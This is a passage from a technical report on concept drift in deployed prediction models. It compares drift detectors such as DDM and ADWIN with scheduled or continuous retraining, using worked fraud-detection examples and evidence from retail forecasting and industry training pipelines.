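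An earlier benchmark, *OEBench* (2023), is less reassuring. It tests continuously learning algorithms on two real data streams and on shuffled copies of them. The error fell steadily on the shuffled copies but spiked sharply in the original order, even though the models kept learning. Two streams are too few to estimate how common such spikes are.

### Decay, or simply a harder year

A deployed model can lose accuracy because it is out of date or because the later period is harder for any model to predict. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes a way to separate these causes. It divides the data into periods, trains a model for each period on all data up to the end of that period, and tests every model on every period.

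For example, suppose a model trained on data up to 2022 scores 0.88 on held-out cases from the same period and 0.80 on cases from 2025. If a model trained on data up to 2024 scores 0.81 on the 2025 cases, two more years of data raised the score by only 0.01, and most of the drop came from 2025 being a harder year or from changes during that year. If the newer model scored 0.87 instead, most of the drop would be due to the older model's outdated training data.

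Ordinary benchmarks hide drift because they shuffle the data before splitting it. *TabReD* (2024) compares shuffled and time-ordered splits of the same size on industry tables, and finds that the two rank types of model differently. Boosted decision trees did relatively better on the shuffled data, possibly because they exploited clues about the future that a deployed model would not have. A company that chooses its model on shuffled data may therefore choose one that does worse than the alternatives once deployed.

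Even a short gap between the training data and deployment can reduce accuracy. Engineers often train on older records and hold back the newest ones to decide when to stop training. Cai and Ye found that this keeps the most useful data out of training, since the newest records most closely resemble the future. When they held back a random sample instead and tested on the same later period, most models improved, especially those that predict by looking up similar past cases. Random sampling also made results less stable, so they designed a time-ordered split that gave similar accuracy with more stable results.

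Tabular foundation models, a more recent type of model, are neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new one with little or no further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that every one tested also did worse under distribution shift. The gap ranged from 0.003, which few operators would notice, to 0.060, depending on the type of shift.

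### How often sales forecasts need retraining

Retail forecasting allows a direct test of how much retraining helps, because true sales are known soon after each forecast. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models, each trained on thousands of products at once. One dataset contained daily sales of about 28,000 product-and-store combinations at Walmart, and the other, weekly sales of about 15,000 products from 46 online retailers. Zanotti varied the time between full retrains from one week to one year and compared forecasts for the same test year.

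Models not retrained for the whole year had errors less than 5% higher than those of models retrained every week. On the Walmart data, the differences between retraining schedules were not statistically significant. On the online data, retraining less than once a week reduced the error.

Forecasts of a range of possible sales, which retailers need in order to decide how much spare stock to hold, were more sensitive to how often the models were retrained. On the Walmart data, they got steadily worse as the time between retrains grew, though by no more than about 5–6%. On the online data, they were best when the models were retrained about every four weeks.

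Retraining less often reduced computing time by more than it reduced accuracy. Monthly retraining often cut computing time by 75% compared with weekly retraining, and training once for the whole year cut it by about 90%. For a retailer of Walmart's size, Zanotti estimates that daily-data forecasts would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. On the Walmart data, retraining less often saved much less for neural networks than for simpler methods.

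Zanotti also calculated the best retraining interval for each product. For ordinary forecasts, it averaged three to four weeks at Walmart and eight to ten weeks for the online retailers. The study calculated these intervals from the same year of data it used to judge accuracy, so no retailer could have known them in advance.

Zanotti's *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) adds a third dataset and examines stability, meaning how much the forecast for a given date changes as that date approaches. Large revisions are expensive for a retailer that has already placed orders. Retraining less often left the forecasts as stable as before, and often made them more stable.

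Zanotti notes that neither retail dataset contains strong trends or concept drift, which is the main limit on these results. They show that a retailer loses little by retraining rarely when demand patterns are steady, but not how much it would lose in a year like 2020.

The frozen models also had recent sales among their inputs, an advantage that many deployed models lack. A model trained eleven months earlier still received last week's figures, so if demand for a product halved, its forecast would soon fall too, without retraining. Such a model learns roughly that next week will resemble the last few weeks, adjusted for the time of year, and this relationship changes far more slowly than sales do. A bank could give its fraud model a similar input, such as the recent fraud rate among comparable payments, but label delay would keep that figure several weeks out of date.

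## The case for detecting drift first and adapting only then

In Zanotti's retail data, infrequent retraining did little harm because demand was steady. Supporters of triggered adaptation would monitor models like these and retrain them only when a detector raises an alarm.

Advocates of detecting drift first argue partly from cost. A bank that retrains its fraud model every night fits 365 models a year, and checking each one before it is deployed may cost more than the computing. If the pattern of fraud changes four times a year, a bank with a perfect detector fits only four models. Monitoring takes few resources by comparison, since some detectors store only a handful of numbers.

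Some operators care more about adapting quickly after a sudden change. Suppose the bank retrains every night on a sliding window of ninety days, and a data breach raises the fraud rate among large payments from new devices from 4% to 12% overnight. Ten days after the breach, even if every label arrived immediately, only a ninth of the window would be new data, and the model would estimate a fraud rate of about 4.9%. The estimate would not pass the bank's 10% limit until the 68th day. If an alarm led the bank to drop all data from before the breach, the estimate would approach 12% as soon as enough new payments had come in. The advantage is smaller for gradual drift, because there is no clear date before which to drop the data.

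A drift alarm can also prompt people to look for a cause that calls for something other than retraining, such as a data breach or a faulty thermometer. A system that updates every night may adapt to the changed data without anyone noticing the problem.

Most detectors monitor the model's errors. The main reason, according to Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, is that these detectors respond only when predictions get worse, whereas detectors that monitor the inputs may raise alarms over harmless changes. However, error-based detectors need true outcomes soon after the predictions, and a bank does not get them that quickly.

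### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced the best-known error-based detector, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection*. DDM assumes that a model that keeps learning from a stable source should make fewer errors over time, or at least no more, so it treats a significant rise in errors as a sign that the source has changed.

1. After each labelled example, update p, the share of predictions so far that were wrong, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1−p)/i), where i is the number of examples so far.
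2. If p + s is the lowest value yet, store the current p and s as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min, issue a warning and start storing examples.
4. If p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min, declare drift, train a new model on the examples stored since the warning, and start counting again.

If the error falls after a warning without having reached the drift level, the method treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

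The standard deviation s measures how far an observed error rate typically differs from the true one by chance. For a true rate of 10%, it is about 0.95 percentage points after 1,000 examples and 0.3 points after 10,000. Both rules add s to p on the left side, so p has to rise by only about two standard deviations, not three, to trigger an alarm.

Suppose a model has made errors on 10% of 1,000 examples. Then p_min is 0.1, s_min is 0.0095, and the drift level is 0.1285. The error rate then jumps to 30%. After 104 more examples, the model has made about 131 errors in 1,104, so p is 0.1188, s is 0.0097, and their sum just passes the drift level. The warning came at the 49th of these examples, so the new model has 56 examples to learn from.

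If the same jump comes after 10,000 examples, the alarm goes off 308 examples later. The running average p covers every example since the last alarm, so a long stable period dilutes the new errors. For a large jump, the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of earlier examples.

DDM takes far longer to detect small changes. If the error rises from 10% to only 12% after 10,000 examples, DDM declares drift about 4,800 examples later. If the same rise comes after 1,000 examples, DDM issues a warning after about 1,900 more but never declares drift, because p + s peaks at about 0.121, below the drift level of 0.1285. These figures assume the expected number of errors, so random variation in a real stream would make an alarm come earlier or later.

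The change at the bank is small. Suppose 1% of the payments it approves turn out to be fraudulent, and large payments from new devices account for 0.2 points of that. If the fraud rate among those large payments triples, the total rises to 1.4%. If this happens after 10,000 labelled payments, DDM would need about 13,000 more to raise an alarm. A large bank handles that many in minutes or hours, but their labels arrive weeks later.

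Later variants address the slowdown. The Reactive Drift Detection Method discards old examples, and another method replaces the plain average with an exponentially weighted one that gives recent errors more weight.

### What the 2004 experiments found

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams with 1,000 examples in each stable period. They trained a perceptron (a simple linear model), a neural network and a decision tree, each with and without the detector. Using the detector reduced the neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2% on one stream and from 48.9% to 1.9% on another. The perceptron gained little, and on three streams its error was slightly higher with the detector.

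The model without a detector was a weak baseline because it kept every example it had seen. Several of the streams reversed all the labels at the change, so it learned from examples that contradicted one another. The results show that dropping outdated data helps, but a system can also do that without a detector.

The researchers also used real records from an Australian electricity market to predict whether the price would be above or below its average over the past day. They compared training on all the data, on the last year, and on the period that DDM selected, roughly the last eighty days. To get a lower bound on the error, they tried more than 130 starting dates for the training data and kept the one that proved best in hindsight.

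| Training data | Error on the last day | Error on the last week |
|---|---|---|
| All available | 18.7% | 23.5% |
| Last year | 12.5% | 24.7% |
| Period selected by DDM | 10.4% | 19.9% |
| Best period in hindsight | 10.4% | 19.0% |

The last day contains only 48 predictions, so the gap between 12.5% and 10.4% is one prediction. Over the last week's 336 predictions, the tree trained on DDM's period made 67 errors and the tree trained on all the data made 79. This gain is useful, but it comes from one week in one market.

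In a test for false alarms, the detector never signaled drift on census records collected at one point in time, where the relationship between inputs and labels should be stable.

### ADWIN and its adjustable window

DDM compares a model's current error rate with its lowest past error rate. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, instead compares older and newer parts of a window of recent prediction results, without fixing the length of either part in advance. It records 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the window grows as long as ADWIN detects no change.

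After each new example, ADWIN considers every way of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ entries and a newer part with n₁. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε for any cut, it signals a change and drops the oldest entries until no cut shows such a difference. The threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

When one part is much longer than the other, m is close to the length of the shorter part. The shorter the newer part is, therefore, the larger the difference needed to trigger an alarm.

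The user sets the confidence parameter δ to limit false alarms. If the true error rate has stayed the same throughout the window, ADWIN cuts the window at any given step with probability at most δ. The n inside the logarithm raises the threshold to allow for the many possible cuts that ADWIN tests.

With δ = 0.002, a jump from 10% to 30% after 1,000 examples triggers an alarm 226 examples later, when ε first falls below 0.2, the size of the jump. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises the delay only to 320 examples, because ε depends on the logarithm of δ.

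Testing every cut takes a lot of computation, so Bifet and Gavaldà also developed a faster version, ADWIN2, which groups older entries into blocks and tests only the cuts between blocks. Common software uses a tighter threshold that accounts for how much the errors vary, which would usually raise the alarm sooner than these figures suggest.

### Other ways to watch errors and inputs

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) counts the examples between consecutive errors. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, the method adds twice the standard deviation of these counts to their average and divides the sum by its highest value so far. It warns when this ratio falls below 0.95 and declares drift when it falls below 0.90.

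For a model with a 10% error rate, EDDM's drift level corresponds to a running error rate of about 11%, regardless of how many examples the model has seen. In the worked example, DDM's drift level corresponds to 11.9% after 1,000 examples and 10.6% after 10,000. EDDM is therefore more sensitive than DDM early on and less sensitive later. A rise of one percentage point after 1,000 examples is little more than one standard deviation, which helps explain why Khan and Sadaoui call EDDM sensitive to noise.

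The Page–Hinkley test comes from industrial quality control. It adds up how far each new error value lies above the average so far, minus a small allowance d:

M(t) = Σ (eᵢ − ēᵢ − d), summed over examples 1 to t

Here eᵢ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and ēᵢ is the average of these values up to example i. While the error rate is stable, the sum M(t) tends to fall. The test raises an alarm when M(t) exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a limit λ. A higher λ gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

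The table shows how many examples each method would need after a change, assuming the number of errors equals its expected value. ADWIN uses δ = 0.002, and Page–Hinkley uses d = 0.005 and λ = 50.

| Examples before the change | Change in error rate | DDM | ADWIN | Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% to 30% | 104 | 226 | 294 |
| 10,000 | 10% to 30% | 308 | 215 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 10% to 12% | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
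| 10,000 | 10% to 12% | about 4,800 | no alarm | about 4,300 |

ADWIN and Page–Hinkley detect large jumps without the slowdown that DDM has after a long stable period. To detect a rise from 10% to 12%, ADWIN would need well over 20,000 examples from before the change. The table does not rank the methods, because looser settings would make any of them faster but cause more false alarms.

Detectors can also monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) notes that this can signal a change before the true outcomes are known. For example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of one input, such as payment amounts. For every amount, it calculates the share of payments below that amount in each sample, then takes the largest gap between the two shares.

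In *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*, Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020) built the detector KSWIN on this test. For every input, KSWIN compares the 30 newest examples with 30 drawn at random from the older part of a sliding window. It raises an alarm when the gap exceeds √(−ln α / r), where r is the sample size and α the accepted chance of a false alarm in one test. Because so many tests produce false alarms by chance, Raab and colleagues set α at 0.0001, which means the gap must exceed 0.55. KSWIN would therefore miss a moderate shift, but it would raise an alarm if 20% of older payments were below €50 and 80% of the newest were, since the gap would be at least 0.6.

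Raab and colleagues assume that whenever the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, the mix of inputs changes too. In the first table of this report, the fraud rate tripled while the mix stayed the same, so no test on inputs could have detected the change.

Khan and Sadaoui instead describe running KSWIN on the model's errors. Each error is recorded as 0 or 1, so the gap KSWIN measures is the difference between two error rates. With 30 examples in each sample and α = 0.05, that difference must exceed 32 percentage points, so KSWIN would catch the 20-point jump from 10% to 30% only if the samples happened to differ by more than the true rates do.

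### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response to detected drift is a reset, in which the system discards the model and trains a new one from scratch. This removes every outdated pattern, but the new model predicts badly until it has seen enough examples.

DDM reduces the problem by training the new model on the examples since the warning. A slower alarm leaves more of these examples. In the worked example, the new model gets 56 examples if the error rate jumps to 30% after 1,000 examples, and 157 if it jumps after 10,000. After the slow rise from 10% to 12%, it gets nearly 2,900. A fast alarm limits the old model's errors but leaves little data to train the new one, so an operator may prefer to keep the old model running while more data arrive. With ADWIN, the new model can train on the entries left in the window, since they date mostly from after the change.

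Raab and colleagues use a model that represents each class by a few typical points, called prototypes, and assigns a new case to the class of the nearest one. After an alarm, they move all the prototypes to the average of the 30 newest examples, then train them on those examples. They argue that a false alarm does no harm because moving the prototypes this way lowers the error when the old and new distributions differ enough. But in a false alarm the distributions do not differ, so the argument does not cover false alarms.

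A system can also replace only the part of a model that has become inaccurate. Each branch of a decision tree handles its own kind of case, so it can have its own drift detector. In *Learning in Dynamic Environments*, an alarm at one point in the tree removes only the branches below it. Bifet and Gavaldà (2009), in *Adaptive learning from evolving data streams*, also place change detectors inside their Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive.

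A detector that monitors only part of the data can find local drift sooner. The bank's detector, monitoring all payments, needed about 13,000 to detect that fraud had tripled in one group. A DDM detector monitoring only large payments from new devices, with 500 of them in its history, would raise an alarm after 136 more. Such payments make up one in twenty, so the alarm would come after about 2,700 payments in all. The rest of the model, which still works, would stay in place. However, a tree with hundreds of branches runs hundreds of tests, and some will raise alarms by chance.

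### A comparison of fifteen methods

Khan and Sadaoui (2026) tested eleven detectors and four ensembles on the artificial streams and two real datasets mentioned earlier. They ran each method with naive Bayes (a simple probability model) and with a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as examples arrive). When a detector signaled drift, they retrained the model on the most recent examples. The table gives the average AUROC for the Hoeffding tree, the better model overall. The first two rows show the range across detectors.

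| Method | Sudden drift, artificial | Gradual drift, artificial | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five detectors that track the error rate or the distance between errors | 0.58–0.69 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Six detectors that compare two windows, including ADWIN and KSWIN | 0.60–0.61 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy Updated Ensemble | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
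| Accuracy Weighted Ensemble | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Dynamic Weighted Majority | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The choice of detector made little difference. The ensembles did much better on artificial data, although an ensemble of up to fifteen models has an advantage over a single tree even without drift. Adaptive Random Forest, the best ensemble on artificial streams, runs a detector for each tree, so its result is compatible with the case for detection. The Accuracy Updated Ensemble, the best on real data, has no detector. It reweights its members by their error on each new block of data and updates the best ones.

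On two of the three streams with gradual drift, a single Hoeffding tree had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 with every detector, which is no better than guessing. These streams contain no noise and thousands of examples between drifts, so a tree that retrained properly should have learned them. The study used a window of 50 examples, and retraining on so few may explain the poor results. Late or missing alarms are another possible cause, but Khan and Sadaoui report neither the number of alarms nor the detection delays.

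The real-data figures may also be unreliable, because those for the five detectors in the first row reappear in the same order for the first five detectors in the second. Different methods are unlikely to agree so exactly, and a copying error seems more likely. The study also includes no model without a detector, so it cannot show how much the alarms helped.

### Thresholds that change over time

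All these detectors need a threshold, which users generally set once. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, argue that the threshold should change as the data change. They reason that the aim is accurate prediction, not accurate detection. Even a detector that catches every change immediately, with no false alarms, can make predictions worse if it triggers retraining after a tiny change and the model loses useful knowledge. They also prove that no single threshold is best for every dataset, model and adaptation method.

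Their main theorem states that the best sequence of thresholds is at least as good as the best fixed one. Part of this is true by definition, since a fixed threshold is a sequence that never changes. To show that a sequence can do better, they divide a stream into segments and use the best threshold for each. An operator would have to know those thresholds in advance, and the theorem does not guarantee that any practical method will find them.

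The practical method that Lu and colleagues propose runs a short contest after each alarm. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and the detector's statistic was 0.42 for the previous batch of data and is 0.55 for the current one. The system then runs three models side by side for the next few batches:

- One model adapts as if the alarm had come a batch earlier. If it predicts best, the alarm was late, and the threshold falls to 0.42.
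- Another adapts to the current batch. If it wins, the threshold stays at 0.50.
- The third is the old model, unchanged. If it wins, the alarm was probably false, and the threshold rises to just above 0.55.

The new model is tested against the old one, and the better of the two goes into service. Some of the benefit may therefore come from this test rather than from the better threshold.

In the most striking case, which uses airline data, one detector's alarms fell from 36 to 3 and accuracy rose from 48.6% to 58.3%. The naive Bayes model in that case also trained on every batch, so it combined triggered and continuous adaptation. When the same model trained only after alarms, accuracy rose from 48.6% to just 49.9%.

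Most other combinations of detector, model and dataset also improved, often by one to three percentage points. The largest gains came with neural networks. On one artificial stream, a network with KSWIN improved from 77.7% to 94.1% accuracy. There were exceptions, mainly on the airline data, where the accuracy of naive Bayes with another detector fell from 55.6% to 52.2% when the model trained only after alarms. Lu and colleagues attribute these losses to chance, because the wrong model can come out ahead in a short comparison. Changing the length of the comparison from one batch to ten made little difference.

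Comparing the models requires labels for every batch used. A retailer could finish such a comparison within days, but the bank would have to wait weeks to learn which of the three models had performed best.

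## The case for updating continuously without detecting drift

A bank's customers, the criminals who target them and the bank's own rules all keep changing, at different speeds. Supporters of continuous adaptation therefore see little use in learning that drift has begun, and they accept that some updates are unnecessary.

Their main objection is that detectors react late to slow change. Suppose a model's error rate stays at 10% for 1,000 examples, then rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points per 1,000 examples. If the number of errors matches its expected value, DDM raises an alarm about 26,600 examples after the rise begins, when the error rate has reached 12.7%. If the bank instead retrained every 5,000 examples, the error rate would rise by at most 0.5 points between retrains, although each new model would start slightly out of date because some of its training data would be old.

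False alarms can also do harm if each one triggers a reset. A scheduled retrain on a long window carries less of this risk because, if nothing has changed, the new model learns from about as much data as the old one and should be about as accurate.

Without a detector, the bank doesn't need to set an alarm threshold, but it must still choose how much past data to train on. In the earlier example of a data breach, a model retrained nightly on a 90-day window took 68 days to raise its fraud estimate above the bank's 10% limit. With a 14-day window it would take 11 days, but it would train on about a sixth of the data, so its estimates would vary by chance about 2.5 times as much.

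### How long the training window should be

Theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s. A model trained on the latest w examples has two kinds of error. Statistical error comes from having too little data and shrinks in proportion to 1/√w. Drift error comes from data that no longer match the present. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes by D with each new example, the oldest example in the window is out of date by about D × w. Adding the two gives

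error ≈ A/√w + D × w

where A is larger for more complex models, which need more data. The error is smallest where its derivative, −A/(2w^(3/2)) + D, equals zero:

w = (A / 2D)^(2/3)

The table shows the result for A = 1.

| Drift per example | Window ten times too short | Best window | Window ten times too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.0001 | 29 examples, error 0.19 | 292 examples, error 0.088 | 2,924 examples, error 0.31 |
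| D = 0.000001 | 630 examples, error 0.040 | 6,300 examples, error 0.019 | 63,000 examples, error 0.067 |

When drift is a hundred times slower, the best training window is about 22 times as long and the error is 4.6 times smaller. A wrong guess about the speed of drift can make the error much larger. If a bank expects slow drift and trains on 6,300 examples, its error will be 0.64 if drift is fast. If it expects fast drift and trains on 292 examples, its error will be 0.059 if drift is slow, three times the minimum for slow drift.

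The formula overstates the drift error because the average example in the window is only half as old as the oldest. Halving the drift term makes the best window about 60% longer but doesn't change the trade-off.

If the bank replaces its model every R examples, the model in service is R/2 examples old on average, which also adds about D × R/2 to the error. With D = 0.000001 and the best window, retraining every 1,000 examples adds 0.0005 to an error of 0.019, while retraining every 20,000 adds 0.01. The best interval also depends on what each retrain costs. Label delay adds error in the same way, so labels that arrive 20,000 examples late add 0.02 however often the bank retrains.

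*A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) includes a small test of how far back training data should go at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Snap's model learns from past experiments to predict how strongly a change will affect different users. Its AUUC score is higher when it ranks users more accurately by the size of the effect. The model scored 0.53 (±0.06) when trained on experiments from the last 90 days and 0.43 (±0.05) when trained on those from the last 180 days, with the same rules for choosing experiments. The margins just overlap, so this is only moderate evidence that the older experiments made the model worse.

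### Choosing a window without knowing the speed of drift

Nobody knows D in practice. The bank cannot measure it directly either, because each moment supplies a single payment, which reveals very little about the distribution it came from. Earlier algorithms therefore relied on a limit on D known in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, showed that an algorithm can do nearly as well without one. It chooses the window as follows:

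1. Start with r = 1, the latest example.
2. For every candidate model, compare its average loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) on the latest r examples with its average loss on the latest 2r. Take the largest difference.
3. If that difference is at most four times the statistical error expected for r examples, double r and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, or when there are fewer than 2r examples, stop and train on the latest r.

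If the two windows roughly agree, doubling the data reduces the statistical error by more than drift can add. If they clearly disagree, some examples in the longer window come from a distribution quite different from today's, and any window that includes them risks a large drift error. The algorithm never estimates D. It may miss a slow drift, but a drift too small to notice at a given window length does limited harm at that length.

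The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ,

error ≤ c × min over r of [ C₁/√r + Δ(r) + C₂ × √(log(log(r+1)/δ) / r) ]

The error here is the largest gap, over all candidate models, between a model's average loss in the chosen window and its true expected loss today. Δ(r) is the largest difference between today's distribution and that of any of the latest r examples. C₁ and C₂ depend on the set of candidate models, and c is a fixed constant. The first term is the statistical error and the second is the drift error. The third is a small addition needed for the bound to hold with high probability at every window length the algorithm tries.

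The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, although each may come from a different distribution. Independence is doubtful for the bank, since one criminal can make a string of fraudulent payments. The theorem also assumes uniform convergence, meaning that the average losses of all candidate models approach their true values together, at a rate of 1/√r. For yes-or-no classifiers, this holds when the set of candidates has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. Whoever applies the method must also know C₁ and C₂ and be able to compute the comparison in step 2.

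If there is no drift, the algorithm uses more than half of all available data, and its guarantee is almost as good as it would be if the absence of drift were known in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, for classification, no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The bound depends on how far past distributions are from today's, regardless of how much they moved in between. Suppose the distribution alternates between two versions that are 0.001 apart, switching with every example. A method designed for steady drift of 0.001 per example would train on about 100 examples and guarantee an error of about 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The adaptive algorithm can keep using more data, which brings its guaranteed error down toward about 0.001.

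The constant factors matter, however. For steady drift with A = 1, ignoring chance variation and logarithmic terms, the algorithm would choose 2,048 examples when D is 0.0001 and 65,536 when D is 0.000001. The window is correctly longer for slower drift, but both windows are seven to ten times too long because step 3 allows such large differences. By the earlier formula, the errors are 0.23 and 0.069, which are 2.6 and 3.7 times the minimum. The constant in the proof is in the hundreds, so the theorem establishes how the error scales with drift but does not guarantee a small error on any particular dataset.

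For classifiers, the comparison in step 2 can be done by flipping the labels of the newer half of the latest 2r examples, then finding the candidate model that best fits all 2r. If both halves follow the same rule, no model fits well because the flipped labels contradict the others, but if the rule has reversed, a single model can fit everything. Mazzetto and Upfal list as a limitation that finding the best-fitting model exactly takes too long for many types of model.

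The procedure resembles ADWIN, except that it compares the losses of all candidate models rather than the errors of one. It also raises no alarm and only selects the data for an update that will happen anyway. A system could combine models from several windows instead of choosing one.

Two later papers relax some of the conditions. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) presents a method for estimating how often each of many possible values occurs, such as each product's share of a retailer's sales. The original method requires the number of possible products in advance and assumes the worst case for the statistical error. The new one measures that error from the data, so it can use a shorter window if, for example, a shop stocks 1,000 products but ten account for nearly all sales. It also allows the range of products to change over time.

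*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that replaces true labels with guesses from several imperfect labellers, such as simple rules or crowd workers. It compares how often the labellers agree in shorter and longer windows. In tests on artificial data, images and video, it stayed accurate as the drift changed, while strategies with a fixed window did not consistently do so. It needs at least three labellers that are right more than half the time and make independent mistakes. A bank could use such guesses while it waits for complaints, but its fraud rules probably tend to miss the same frauds.

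### Incremental updates

Retraining from scratch takes more computing as the training data grow. Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues (2023), in *Continual learning for predictive maintenance*, note that retraining on all old and new data eventually becomes infeasible. Incremental updates avoid this problem, and the simplest example is a running estimate of a fraud rate:

new estimate = (1−η) × old estimate + η × y

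Here y is 1 if the latest payment was fraudulent and 0 if not, and η is the learning rate, a small number. Each new payment multiplies the influence of every earlier one by 1−η, so the bank does not need to store old payments.

This estimate has the same random variation and average age of data as one from a sliding window of 2/η − 1 examples, so a window of 292 examples corresponds to η ≈ 0.007. A higher learning rate therefore follows change faster but gives noisier estimates, as a shorter window does.

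A neural network's learning rate has a similar effect, but it only approximates a window because each example changes many weights at once. New examples can overwrite weights that encoded older knowledge, even if that knowledge is still valid. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Hurtado and colleagues describe preventing it as the main aim of most continual-learning methods.

Incremental updates can also leave parts of a model unchanged for too long. *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction* (2025) examines models that predict whether a user will click on an item. If no recent example mentions personal care products, the model learns nothing new about them. In a test on ten successive batches of data, the model ranked examples less accurately when they contained features that had been absent for longer. Giving rare features extra updates is not a simple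 remedy, because the model can overfit the few examples that contain them.

Snap also trains its model incrementally. Each week, the company continues training the existing model on the most recently completed experiments, aiming to capture new behaviour without losing what the model has already learned.

### How often organisations update their models

*When to Retrain* (2026) describes periodic retraining as the common default in deployed systems, partly because there is little evidence about when a more sophisticated policy does better. It also notes that retraining takes time, during which the old model keeps making predictions.

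For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for deployed models in fields such as banking, advertising and autonomous vehicles. The engineers retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months, and none reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. A later paper on the interviews, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), quotes one engineer who described the choice as "finger to the wind". One team started each training run when the last one finished, every three to four hours.

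Several engineers were not worried about slow drift because frequent retraining dealt with it. Many found alerts unhelpful because they monitored so many inputs and outputs that some alert was likely to go off even when the model was working well. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action.

These are the recollections of a small group that the researchers recruited through professional networks and online calls. A team that retrains every day rarely sees how well an older model would have done. The interviews also include problems that a retraining schedule does not solve. One engineer received labels at least two weeks late, and a daily retrain can fail if there are no new labels. Another described an input that sorted a number into ranges. As the data changed, the ranges became useless and the predictions went wrong. Retraining the model alone would not have fixed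 this, because the ranges needed updating too.

Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, analysed records of 3,000 automated training systems at Google that produced more than 450,000 models over four months. On average, each system retrained its model seven times a day, and 1.12% of them did so more than 100 times a day. The total is about 150 models per system, or three weeks' worth at seven a day, so many systems probably ran for only part of the period. The systems retrained by default, but only one retrain in four led to a new model going into service. Some new models were no better than the current one or failed a check, and sometimes the system limited how often it released models.

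Meta uses a model called LEAP to predict how fast an AI training job will run on each available type of hardware. LEAP retrains every night on the last 30 days of jobs, about 750,000 records, and the team tests it on the following day's jobs (Askari, Sun and colleagues, *Look Before You Launch*, 2026). Over 30 nights, the median share of predictions within 20% of the measured speed was 77%.

LEAP needs updating when new hardware arrives. In one experiment, the researchers removed one type of hardware from an alternative model's training data, then tested the model on that type. Accuracy fell by 37 points, compared with 1.7 points when they removed the same number of random records. Once jobs have run on new hardware, the next nightly retrain includes them. Askari and colleagues compare many features and model types but not retraining schedules, so the 77% figure does not show how much nightly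 retraining improves on weekly retraining.

Advertising systems provide more direct evidence. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts clicks for a system handling about 100,000 requests a second. Its normalized entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 0.81% lower than the existing model's. When the researchers froze its weights but kept supplying up-to-date user histories, the advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. At that rate, a 0.81% advantage would disappear in about 16 days. They therefore fine-tune the model every day on the last three days of data.

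Some recommendation systems need updates within minutes. They store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and item, in tables that can exceed 200 terabytes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* that more than 10% of the embeddings in a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, changed within ten minutes of training. Copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte table to the computers that serve users takes more than 26 minutes over a fast network, so the copy is out of date before it arrives.

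Their system, LiveUpdate, instead makes small updates directly on the serving computers, whose processors are at most about 20% busy. These updates take effect within minutes, and the system also uses hourly updates and full retrains. It was 0.04–0.24% more accurate than methods that copy only the changed embeddings. The gain is tiny, but Yu and colleagues cite industry studies in which a 0.1% drop in accuracy cost millions in revenue. Some of the need for speed probably has little to do with concept drift, because a recommender also has to learn about new videos and users.

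### Refreshing the context instead of the weights

A model with fixed weights can also adapt through the inputs it receives at prediction time. Zanotti's frozen sales forecasters did this by using recent sales as inputs. LEAP combines this with retraining. Its most important input is the average speed of the same job's earlier runs, and adding such history raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

Giving a frozen model up-to-date user histories works only while the way it uses them remains valid. Ploshkin and colleagues' frozen model became less accurate even with such histories. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) measures the effects of outdated history summaries and an outdated model separately in search advertising. The model lost 0.38 points of its gain when the stored summaries were five days old, and 3.40 points when the model itself was six months old. The paper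 concludes that an outdated model is much more damaging, but it compares very different lengths of time. The average loss per day was about 0.08 points for outdated summaries and 0.02 for an outdated model, so the summaries may need refreshing more often.

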